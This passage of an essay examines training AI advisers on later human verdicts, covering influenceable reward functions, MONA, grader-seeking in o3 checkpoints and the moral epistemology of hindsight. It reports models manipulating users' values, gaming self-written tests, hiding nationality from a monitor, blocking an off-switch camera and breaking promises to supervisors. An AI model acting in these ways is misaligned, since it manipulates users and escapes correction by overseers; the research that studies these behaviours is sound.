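The changes in values discussed so far have mostly come from life, but an assistant rewarded on later verdicts also has an incentive to produce them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Reinforcement learning usually assumes one fixed reward function, R, which gives the value of each action in each situation. They replace it with a family of functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world, so it can be good by the values she has before it and bad by the values she has afterwards.

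In their main example, Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. He doesn't want to see them and values the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later exposure at +100. Doing nothing is worth 0.

If the developer adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, one exposure earns −100, two earn 0 and three earn +100, so converting Bob earns a positive total only from the third exposure onward. If Bob instead rates everything at the end, after he has been converted, he approves of the first exposure too, so even one exposure earns a positive total. Carroll and colleagues write that rewarding the final judgment gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people, because the person's earlier objections are ignored.

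They consider ordinary RLHF similar to this, since raters score an answer after it has had a chance to persuade them. Hindsight verdicts exclude some of that persuasion, because a buyer who was told something false about a television finds out when it arrives. But an assistant that talks with someone for six months has much more time to change her values. Liang and colleagues' guarantee for simulated hindsight doesn't cover such changes, because their formulas hold her preferences θ fixed.

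Suppose the assistant in the care-home case has two options. It can discuss the promise fairly, which leaves the daughter's values as they are, or it can keep telling her that promises to people with dementia are only feelings of guilt. The table shows how she would rate each option with her present values and with the values she would have after six months of being told this.

| Choice | Rating by her present values | Rating by her changed values |
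|---|---|---|
| Keep her father at home with more help | +2 | −1 |
| Move him to the care home | −3 | +4 |

If the assistant leaves her values alone, it can earn at most +2, by recommending more help at home. If it changes her values and recommends the move, it earns +4. A developer who bases the reward on her later verdict would give the assistant two extra points for an outcome that she now considers five points worse. The extra reward comes from the change in her values rather than from the move going better than expected, since she would rate the same move at −3 if her values hadn't changed.

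If the attempt to change her works with probability q, and she moves her father either way, the assistant earns 4q − 3(1 − q) on average. That is more than 2 when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Training can favor such attempts even if no one at the company wants them.

The numbers alone don't show that anything bad has happened. If the daughter's present sense of duty came from years of bullying by her father, and the six months of conversations were good therapy, many people would welcome the change even though the table could be the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob. The mathematics shows that the two versions of a person disagree, but it may not show which one is right.

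They compare eight ways to choose whose values count, and all of them have problems.

| Whose values score the advice | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment, added up | Changing her pays off if her later ratings are high enough |
| Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Those she has at the start | The assistant may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
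| Those she would have developed without the assistant | The assistant gets no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Those she has at each moment, with a ban on changing how they develop | The assistant may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those she has now, looking only at the next step | Some harmful influence works in one step |
| One set that the developer considers correct | The developer has to know which set is correct |
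| All those she could come to have, each of which must rate the assistant at least as good as no assistant | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

Judging the advice by the daughter's present values may not protect her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that followed the young Derek's values would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable the older Derek became.

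Shortening the training horizon (the stretch of future rewards that an assistant is trained to maximize) doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which a person can irreversibly change from one set of values to another. They prove that if her average rating after the change can exceed the best average available without it, maximizing the sum of her ratings, each given at the time, favors changing her when the horizon is long enough. A short horizon removes some of this incentive but can create others. Clickbait attracts attention today and reduces trust later, so a system trained to maximize only immediate rewards will use it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

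### Approving each step in advance

Another response is to stop rewarding the assistant for later verdicts. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* presents a version in which the agent takes the action that its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". According to *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, the hope was that such an agent would not lie to its supervisors because they would not want it to. Sobel's objections would apply again if "upon reflection" meant having full information, but an actual overseer can give a rougher judgment.

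*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its immediate reward, r₀, plus the discounted rewards that follow it. MONA replaces the later rewards with a₀, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help in future, so the total is r₀ + a₀.

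The overseer considers future consequences, but the training does not reward the system for actual outcomes. A multi-step plan can therefore earn a reward only if each step looks sensible to the overseer when the system takes it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then to write code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA scored lower than the other model on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones.

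In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide on the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while positive cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion, then approved or rejected the loan accordingly. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions.

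The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so they could push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on hindsight instead of the overseer's prediction of whether a summary would help. They passed the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and based approval on the result. The hidden signals came back, and the model being trained had learned to write summaries that influenced the copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what it leads to. They contrast this with the simulated hindsight of Liang and colleagues, and consider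 foresight safer for future systems that are much more capable than people.

In the daughter's case, suppose that in the first month the assistant can discuss her promise fairly or dismissively, and an overseer scores the fair discussion 0 and the dismissive one −1. With the later ratings from the table above and no discounting, the fair discussion totals 0 + 2 = 2 and the dismissive one −1 + 4 = 3, so ordinary training favors the dismissive one. MONA uses only the overseer's scores, so it favors the fair one. But if the overseer also finds it comforting to hear that promises are just guilt and scores the dismissive discussion +1, MONA will favor the dismissive one too.

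MONA doesn't prevent flattery, because flattery can work in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA-trained agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for its current action, but no incentive to use that action to influence later approvals. They say other methods have to deal with undesirable single steps. Hindsight may be one such method, since it can expose a misleading answer that the overseer believed. But it is hard to combine with MONA, because showing the overseer the results brings back the incentive that MONA removes.

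With MONA, developers also give up good plans that the overseer can't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would have had difficulty producing it. Silver and Sutton objected to this limit when they criticized human "prejudgement", and Farquhar and colleagues accept it in exchange for safety. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it. Their experiments were also small. The two with language models had only two steps each, far fewer than months of conversation about a parent would involve.

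For moral advice, the size of this drawback would depend on how often good advice looks wrong at first. An overseer who thinks promises to parents are absolute would mark down every step towards the care home, including steps the daughter would have been right to take. Later results could not correct the overseer's judgment through the reward.

### Do trained models favor their grader?

So far, the case for worrying about influence rests on incentives and small experiments. There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models more responsive to the person or system that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points of a training run without safety training. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes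 its grader rewards.

One saved version of the model showed the tendency openly. The prompt asked for a random odd number but included stray text indicating that a grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned about this text and answered 4. Such examples are a poor measure of the tendency, however, because a model may detect that it is being tested and fit its answer to what the testers seem to want.

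The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and similar documents. One copy of each model trained on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. Another copy trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which they needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

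| Version of o3 | Believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. On two of the four main tests, the measured increase was small and its direction sometimes uncertain.

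This is good evidence that the tendency grew in one training run. The models had no safety training, though, and the grader was an automatic program. The researchers measured whether models adapted to their grader's preferences, not whether they tried to change them. If the grader were the daughter six months later, a model that had learned to seek her approval could earn it by giving her good advice. It would try to change her values only if that was easier or won more approval, as in the example above.

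The result also makes it harder to check an assistant for manipulation. A reward-seeking model that recognizes a test may behave well because it expects the testers to reward good behavior. MONA would not necessarily prevent this, because its overseer also grades the model.

### When a later verdict deserves weight

Some changes of mind should count. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks our future reasons sometimes have authority over what we should decide now. If the daughter now approves of the move because she has learned how her father spends his days, her verdict deserves more weight than her first impression, especially if she learned this from visits and the staff. It deserves much less if she relied on the assistant's account, or if the assistant had spent months telling her which feelings to trust.

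Based on Harman's argument, the developer could also ask the daughter whether she would advise a friend in the same position to move her own father. Harman thinks that parents can be glad their grown son is deaf and still choose an implant for another baby. Similarly, the daughter might be unable to wish her own past had been different but still tell her friend to wait. Her advice to the friend is probably better evidence about the choice, because it depends less on her attachment to how her own life turned out. But the assistant could still influence that advice, because if it has led her to think that promises are only guilt, she will tell her friend the same thing.

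The developer could also ask her in advance which changes of mind she would trust. She might say she would trust one that came from seeing her father settle, but not one that came from hearing the same argument every week. A later verdict that met her conditions would more plausibly be her own. But she should be able to revise those conditions, because otherwise the developer would be holding her to her old views as firmly as young Derek held his older self to poetry.

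To measure how much an assistant changes people, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to either the full assistant or a version that gives only facts about care homes. Suppose 60% of each group say at the start that a promise to a parent still binds when keeping it is a burden. Six months later, 50% of the facts-only group and 35% of the full-assistant group say so. The 15-point difference is an estimate of the assistant's effect. That effect isn't necessarily bad, because a good ethics course might do the same. To judge it, someone would have to read the conversations and decide whether the assistant gave its reasons openly, presented the other side and avoided flattery.

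The developer is badly placed to make that judgment alone, since high ratings help sell the product. The user can't do it reliably either, since some Claude users still approved after adopting false beliefs. An outside auditor would be better, if users agreed to share their conversations and the auditor's pay did not depend on the ratings. The auditor should look at ordinary conversations as well as staged tests, because a reward-seeking model might recognize the tests. In the daughter's case, the auditor would read everything the assistant had told her about promises, and give her verdict less weight if she had heard only one side.

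## What consequences can show about a moral claim

Suppose the auditor finds that the assistant treated the promise fairly. Then the daughter judged for herself after six months, knowing how the move went, that she was right to move her father. But it is still unclear whether anything she saw in those months is evidence about the promise. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether events can count for or against a moral judgment.

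### Three premises in the care-home advice

The assistant's advice rests on an argument with three premises:

- **Safety:** her father will be safer in the care home.
- **Recovery:** she will sleep again and her health will improve.
- **Weighing:** in this case, his safety and her health matter more than keeping the promise.

If all three premises are true, she should move him. Later events can correct the premises about safety and recovery, but it is hard to think of a measurement that would count against the weighing premise. Whether the move goes well or badly, she can treat the result as evidence only about the predictions and keep her view of the promise.

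Success can still make the advice look better supported than it is. Suppose that before the move she gives the safety premise an 80% chance of being true, the recovery premise 70% and the weighing premise 60%. If the three are independent, the chance that all are true is about 34%. Six months later, she knows that her father is safer and that she has recovered, so the chance rises to 60%. Her confidence in the argument has nearly doubled, but she has no more reason than before to think she weighed the promise correctly.

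Facts and values aren't completely separate. She may have given the promise little weight because she assumed her father had forgotten it. If he reminds her of it every evening, she learns that he hasn't and may weigh the promise differently. Even then, the events have changed her moral view by correcting a belief about her father.

### A burning cat and a proton

The best-known argument that observation can't test moral claims comes from Gilbert Harman's *Ethics and observation* (1977). Harman considers the principle that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. The principle seems right for a doctor who can save either five accident victims or one who is more badly hurt. It seems wrong for a doctor who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man in Room 306 for his organs. But when we reject the principle for this reason, we have only compared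 it with our feelings about an imagined case. Physicists also use thought experiments, but they can test their theories against the world as well.

Gilbert Harman asks whether anyone can observe wrongness. If you turn a corner and see some young people pour gasoline on a cat and set it on fire, you immediately think that this is wrong. A physicist sees a vapor trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." Both judgments depend on what the observer already believes, but Harman argues that they have different kinds of explanation. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton, which caused the trail. To explain your thought about the cat, we need only the fire, your eyesight and your moral upbringing. Whether the act really was wrong seems to make no difference to what you thought.

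The argument relies on a rule about evidence. As lecture notes from Harvard University (2022) state it, one thing is evidence for another, in this sense, if and only if the second is part of the best explanation of the first. Nobody can see numbers or moral principles, but mathematics passes the test indirectly because physicists need it to explain what they observe. Gilbert Harman thought that nobody needs moral principles to explain what they observe.

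By this rule, the daughter's hindsight verdict is evidence about her father's life and her own values, but not about whether the promise was binding. A developer who collected a million such verdicts would learn a great deal about how people judge events after living through them, but nothing more about right and wrong.

Gilbert Harman took seriously the view that there are no moral facts but also looked for ways around it, although *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) describes him as inferring that there are none. Claims about the average American don't explain what any particular American does, yet we can have evidence for them because they summarize facts about individual Americans. If moral facts consisted of ordinary facts in some similar way, we could have evidence for them too.

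The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon replied in the 1980s that moral facts often do explain things. One of his examples was Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to help rescue the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in California in the winter of 1846–47. A historian explained Woodworth's failure partly by concluding that he was "no damned good". Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) sets out the disagreement. In Gilbert Harman's view, Woodworth's vanity, indecision and indifference explain everything he did, and calling him a bad person adds nothing to the explanation. Sturgeon's reply is that those traits are what made him a bad person, so his badness does explain what he did.

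Sturgeon also proposed considering whether you would still have thought the young people were doing wrong if they had not been. For the act to be harmless, something else about it would have to be different. If they had been burning an old coat, for example, you would not have objected. Your judgment therefore seems to depend on whether the act is wrong.

Gilbert Harman answered in 1986 that this test is too easy to pass. Someone who thinks wrongness has no effects can still agree that you would not have objected to a burning coat, because the difference between a coat and a cat is enough to explain your reaction. A speedometer would show a different number if the car were going more slowly, but the number does not move the car. Harman wanted an account of how the wrongness itself could influence what anyone thinks.

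Sturgeon's test can't show that a person's moral standard is right, which a developer choosing training data needs to know. A slave trader who thought his business honorable as long as he didn't cheat his customers could also pass the test. If the business had been dishonorable by his standard, he would have been cheating someone, and he would have noticed. Passing shows only that a person's judgments respond to the facts that her own standard picks out. Sturgeon would say that physicists also rely on their background theories when they interpret a vapor trail. That is true, but physicists have many independent ways to discover that a theory is wrong, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for the slave trader.

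### Unmet interests as feedback

Railton (1986) argued in *Moral Realism* that values can explain our experience if they meet two conditions. What is valuable must not depend on what we think is valuable (independence), and it must affect us in ways that can change our minds (feedback).

His simplest example concerns a person's own good, which he ties to what the person would want for himself if fully informed. Lonnie feels ill while traveling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and the milk makes him feel worse. Later he buys some 7-Up because the sign looks familiar, drinks several bottles and feels better the next morning. After a few such trips, he wants clear drinks whenever he feels this way. His body's need for fluids has corrected his desires, though he may never find out why clear drinks help.

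Railton then extends the idea to moral rightness. He defines the right arrangement as the one that would be rational if everyone affected counted equally and all the facts were known. A society that ignores the interests of some group departs from that standard and tends to produce discontent. Morale may fall and authority may weaken while everyone still believes the society is just. The discontent can later lead people to see the injustice and press for change. If Railton is right, his account meets Gilbert Harman's demand, because the injustice helps explain why people come to believe the society is unjust.

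Railton argues that a fact about what ought to be so can explain something, though this may seem odd. He compares it to explaining a roof's collapse by saying that the rafters ought to have been thicker for a house with so much snow. The explanation works because there is a definite answer to how thick the rafters must be to hold the snow.

He acknowledges that social feedback often fails. People may have learned not to want what they lack, or may be too scattered or too frightened to protest. Plantation slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Children and future generations can't organize at all, so they depend on others who care about their interests. The pressure a group can exert also depends on its power. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, slave owners were organized well enough to obtain £20 million in compensation,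 while the people they had enslaved received nothing.

Railton expects feedback to work best where people have similar interests and almost anyone can harm anyone else. His examples are rules against aggression, theft and breaking promises. He expects it to work worst where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and relations between the sexes.

Promises are therefore a favorable case in general, but the daughter's promise to her father is an exception. Friends soon stop relying on someone who keeps letting them down, whereas the father depends on his daughter completely, may not remember her promise and can't turn to anyone else. A developer who waited for complaints would hear least from him. Agitation or weight loss might still reveal that the move had harmed him, if somebody was looking for such signs.

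The theory also depends on Railton's definition of rightness. He accepts that someone can agree that an arrangement is rational from an impartial point of view and still ask whether it is right. He defends the definition as useful and as fitting the role morality plays in our lives, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. Someone who thinks promises bind us even when everyone's interests favor breaking them can accept his entire account of social unrest. She will say that the unrest pushes people toward satisfying interests, which is not always the same as doing right.

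### Experiments in living

Pragmatists judge ideas partly by what happens when people act on them, which gives consequences a broader role in testing values. Mill wrote of "experiments of living", and *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) develops the idea that people test a conception of the good by living according to it. Mill's own youth is an example. His father raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ in quantity but not in kind. At 20, Mill realized that he would not be happy even if all the reforms he was working for came about, and he became depressed. Reading poetry helped, and he came to believe that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He had tried to live by a theory of what is worth wanting and found that he no longer wanted anything. His experience is a reason to doubt the theory as well as a prediction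 about happiness, although it is weak evidence because it comes from one unusual person.

The American philosopher John Dewey turned this into a general method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he regarded value judgments as tools for changing what we do when our habits fail, and thought we should revise them in light of the results. Fuerstein's *Democratic Experiments* explains that, on this view, a value judgment predicts that acting on the value will resolve the dissatisfaction that led us to reconsider, provided we understand what doing so involves, what means it requires and how it affects everything else we care about.

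This gives the daughter a way to test even the weighing premise. She acts on the view that safety and health matter more than the promise, and then finds out whether she can endorse what she did once she has seen all its bad effects. If both of them are safe and well six months later but she still feels that she betrayed her father, that counts against the premise. The test works only if her feelings respond to what happened. She might feel guilty about a sound decision because her father taught her to feel that way as a child, or come to endorse a bad one because she has gotten used to the situation.

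Anderson's main case is the abolition of slavery. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how she introduces it with John Newton, a slave ship captain who later wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". As captain, he bought, raped, tortured and killed people. He was deeply religious but had no moral scruples about it, and he looked back on it in horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade. Anderson argues that powerful people tend to confuse their own interests with what is right until others challenge them.

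Newton's case is a reason to doubt that people will correct their moral standards once they see the results of their actions. Hardly anyone saw more closely what the slave trade did to its victims. Yet if a developer had asked him after each voyage whether it had been right, he would have said yes every time, and his answers would have been well informed.

The results of emancipation showed that some of the beliefs supporting slavery were false. In Fuerstein's summary of Anderson's account, many people had assumed that freed slaves would work only as much as they needed to survive, which would ruin the economy. But wages were enough to motivate them, and industrialization made prosperity less dependent on plantation labor. Fuerstein notes that this does not by itself make slavery immoral, since an efficient system can be unjust. But the economic fear rested largely on the belief that Black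 people were naturally lazy and cared for little beyond subsistence. When free labor discredited that belief, it became harder to deny that they were moral agents like anyone else.

In the evidence so far, emancipation mostly corrected factual premises. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) argues that it also changed moral ideas. In Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, freed people fought over the terms on which they would work. Anderson claims that their resistance changed what others understood freedom to require, and that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' moral arguments supported. This is the best evidence in the emancipation case that practice can improve a moral idea, because the abolitionists already opposed slavery and still had something to learn.

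It is less certain that slavery's wrongness explains why opinion changed. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Brown traces the British antislavery campaign of the late 1780s largely to circumstances created by the American Revolution. Gilbert Harman could take this as a sign that politics explains the change without any moral facts. Railton could reply that politics determined when resistance could succeed, but the harm slavery did explains why people resisted.

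### Deciding whether an experiment succeeded

Calling emancipation a success requires a view about what matters. Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. A planter would count the fall in output as a failure, but for a family with its own farm, working that land was the point of being free. *Reform and the Experiment* (Gabriel, 2023) describes how Americans interested in the British colonies judged how emancipation was going by looking at morality, religious instruction and education. Someone who cared about profits, or about whether people could choose their own work, would have looked at other evidence.

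Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, asks how we could know that abolition was moral learning without assuming that our present beliefs are right. The pragmatist answer is to examine how people changed their minds. If a belief survived only because its defenders profited from it and silenced the people it harmed, we have reason to distrust it before deciding whether it is true. In an interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes her view of what people owe each other as broadly contractualist, meaning roughly that moral rules must be justifiable to everyone who has to live under them. Before emancipation, slave owners were mostly judging their own case. Afterwards, the freed people could challenge both the arrangements and the standards by which others judged them.

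Pragmatists can add that scientists also need assumptions to interpret a result, and can test those assumptions later while relying on others. A family might do the same with values. The daughter can judge the move by her father's comfort today and ask next year whether she has been giving comfort too much weight.

This is a good reply to the charge of arguing in a circle, but it has a moral drawback. A slave owner could deny that the people he enslaved were entitled to any say. The pragmatist can answer that people who judge their own case make more mistakes about all sorts of things, which gives even the owner some reason for doubt. The reply is less helpful when everyone has been heard and they still disagree. The daughter and her brother might visit their father equally often, listen to each other for a year and still disagree about whether she was free to break her promise.

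For training, Anderson's argument suggests that developers should involve the people whom the advice affects in choosing what to measure.

### If moral facts cause nothing

Non-naturalists hold that moral facts exist but are not the kind of facts the sciences study. Two prominent non-naturalists, David Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau, think moral facts need not help cause our observations. They agree with much of what Gilbert Harman said about explanation, but deny that it gives us a reason to stop believing in moral facts.

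Enoch argues that people can have good reasons to believe in things that explain nothing they observe. When the daughter tries to decide what to do, she assumes that there is something she really ought to do and that she could get it wrong. If she were only picking an option, she would have nothing to work out. Enoch concludes that we are entitled to believe in facts about what we ought to do because we can't deliberate without them, much as physicists are entitled to believe in protons because they can't explain their results without them. Shafer-Landau objects that the rule that we should believe only in what explains our observations excludes too much. The rule is itself a claim about what we ought to do, and it doesn't explain any observation either.

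If moral facts have no effects, no later event can be caused by a promise having been binding. Outcomes still matter, because non-naturalists agree that moral facts depend on ordinary ones. Burning a cat is wrong because of what it does to the cat. Someone who knows what happened and applies the right moral principles can work out whether an act was wrong, but the judge has to supply those principles. A hindsight verdict is therefore evidence about moral truth only through the judge's moral competence, meaning her ability to respond to the right facts in the right way.

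A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a judge has to say whether an act was right or wrong. Let f be the chance that she has the relevant facts right, and s the chance that the standard she applies gives the right answer. If she is mistaken about both, assume that the errors cancel out and she is right by accident. Assume also that the two kinds of mistake are independent. Then

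chance of a correct verdict = f·s + (1 − f)·(1 − s)

Suppose hindsight raises f from 60% to 95%.

| Chance that her standard gives the right answer | Correct verdicts before the outcome | Correct verdicts after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 32% |

Hindsight helps a competent judge a great deal, doesn't help a judge whose standard is no better than chance, and makes a judge with a bad standard more reliably wrong. John Newton had a bad standard when he judged his own voyages. A developer can often estimate f by checking what a rater believes against what happened, but would already need to know the moral answers to estimate s.

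### Why anyone would be a competent judge

If moral facts never affect us, it would be puzzling if anyone's standard were more accurate than chance. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the worry with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

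Joyce and the philosopher Sharon Street argue that natural selection may have done something similar to our moral beliefs. It favored attitudes that helped our ancestors cooperate and have children. Street sees no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped them reproduce, so she thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the attitudes they passed on matched those truths. She concludes that moral facts probably depend on our attitudes.

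Enoch replies by appealing to a third factor that links our beliefs to the moral facts without either causing the other. Natural selection favored beliefs that helped people survive, such as the belief that parents should look after their children. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of those beliefs will also be true, even if no moral fact influenced evolution.

Critics can object that Enoch assumes a moral claim, that survival is good, to defend our ability to know moral claims. He can reply that nobody can defend a basic source of knowledge without relying on it somewhere. For example, we check our eyesight against other observations, many of which we make by looking. This seems a fair answer to someone who doubts all moral knowledge, but it is much less useful for deciding between rival judges, because a person with a bad standard could defend it in the same way. Someone who thinks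 loyalty to the tribe matters above everything can point out that evolution favored loyalty too.

Other philosophers object that the debunking argument would also threaten many beliefs that aren't moral. Dale and Saad consider arguments against all moral beliefs the least plausible kind, and also discuss narrower ones aimed at selfishness, revenge or favoring our own species. A narrower argument could give a developer reason to put less weight on some ratings, for example if group loyalty leads raters to condemn outsiders more harshly than neighbors for the same act. Railton makes a similar suggestion about any common moral intuition whose history includes no pressure toward counting everyone's interests.

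A model that learned its moral judgments from the verdicts of human raters is in much the same position as the person who took the pill. Its developers know that training rewarded it for agreeing with the raters, so unless the raters were good judges, its confident agreement with them is no further evidence that they were right.

### Consequences, promises and character

How much an outcome can show also depends on the kind of moral claim. Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best overall results, so for them moral judgments are about outcomes. If the daughter were a consequentialist and learned that moving her father did more harm than she expected, she could revise her judgment directly. She would still have to estimate how he would have done at home, decide how to weigh his distress against her health, and allow for luck.

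Claims about rights are at the other extreme. Suppose the doctor kills the man in Room 306 and all five patients recover fully. Someone who thinks this was murder still has no reason to reconsider. A model rewarded for the number of survivors would learn to recommend the operation, while one rewarded on raters' hindsight verdicts would learn whatever the raters already thought about killing one person to save five.

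Outcomes can settle more about promises. The months after the move might show what her father had wanted from the promise. If he feared being abandoned, daily visits might honor much of it. He might even release her from it when his mind is clear. She may also discover, as the woman in the Dutch study who had reassured her husband did, that keeping it would have demanded far more than either of them imagined when she made it. These discoveries bear on what she promised and how strongly it binds her, but everyone sleeping better does not show that she was entitled to break it.

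Waiting probably helps most with claims about character. A rescue can fail because of the weather, but if an officer repeatedly boasts, hesitates and ignores the people he is meant to help, we can be fairly confident about his character. If the daughter's brother calls her selfish for moving their father, and she then visits him every evening for six months, her brother has good reason to take it back. Similarly, an assistant might call a user's partner cruel after hearing about one argument. The partner's later behavior could show that the assistant was wrong, and a developer could train on such cases.

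Outcomes can show how someone tends to behave, but people can agree that a man never confronts his father and disagree about whether he is cowardly or kind. Still, words like "selfish" and "cruel" have a lot of factual content, so a model that learned to predict behavior accurately would make fewer unjust accusations.

### Judging better than the raters

What a model would learn from later human verdicts depends on which of these philosophers is right. If Gilbert Harman's argument succeeds and morality can't be reduced to ordinary facts, there is no moral truth for the model to get closer to, and it would learn the moral sensibility of people who have seen how things turned out. It could still apply their standards more consistently than they do and with better information, and on reflection they might well prefer its judgments to their own.

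Railton's view gives more reason for hope, because complaints, regrets and recoveries all carry information about people's interests, even when those people don't understand what is wrong, as Lonnie didn't. A model with records from a million families might detect that some arrangement regularly harms parents who can no longer speak, and so judge it better than any one family could. This would require data on how the parents were doing. A model trained only on the children's verdicts would learn to repeat their oversights.

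A pragmatist would object to training the model once on a fixed set of verdicts. Sparks warns that teaching machines to predict human moral judgments "risks calcifying moral thought", since the machines would copy the views of imperfect people at one time and place. Abolitionists learned from freed people because the freed people could refuse the terms they were offered. A model could support this kind of learning by suggesting untried arrangements, but people would have to live with the results and be able to object, and the developer would have to keep updating the model on what they said.

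If the non-naturalists are right, a model can still be more accurate than its individual raters by averaging out their mistakes. If 11 people judge a case independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, and a model that learns the majority view will do as well. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right about 25% of the time, and adding more raters would lower that further.

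A capable model might also detect contradictions in its raters' judgments. The raters might forgive the daughter for breaking a promise to a father who can't remember it, but condemn a man for breaking one to a friend with the same illness. By searching for what could justify the difference, the model might arrive at a better view than theirs. People improve their moral views this way too, and non-naturalism doesn't rule out a machine doing the same.

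However, the reward would discourage the model from acting on what it had worked out. If slave traders in Newton's time had supplied the verdicts, a model would have lost reward every time it condemned the trade, even if the traders had been shown how each voyage ended. To let a model improve on its raters, developers would have to reward good moral reasoning even when it led to an unpopular answer. They would then need to judge the reasoning themselves, because on a question like the daughter's promise, no later event would show whether the model had seen something its raters missed or had made a mistake.

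## Luck and hindsight bias in outcome-based labels

Later events can at least show whether the assistant's predictions about safety and recovery were correct. But what happens to one family depends partly on luck, and people who know how a decision turned out often misjudge it. Either problem can cause good advice to be labeled as bad.

Suppose a man like the daughter's father has a 10% chance of breaking a hip within six months if he moves and a 20% chance if he stays at home, and nothing else is at stake. The assistant should recommend moving. If 1,000 families follow that advice, about 100 of the fathers will still break a hip, and a developer who labels advice by its results will mark those 100 answers as bad. If another 1,000 families are advised to keep their fathers at home and do so, about 800 of those answers will be labeled good. Advice to move gets a good label more often, about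 90% of the time compared with 80%, but a single label is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, had students read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible endings. Other groups did the same after reading which ending had supposedly happened. English-speaking students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff also used three other stories, and in all 24 comparisons people thought an ending more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

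Learning an outcome can be a good reason to revise an estimate, so this difference alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know it. Because of this hindsight bias, a rater who knows that the father broke his hip may think the assistant should have predicted it, and mark down a 10% forecast that was right.

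Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), one of the failures, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main comparisons and an effect of only 0.12 when it pooled them all. The bias may well be real, but its size in this kind of task is uncertain.

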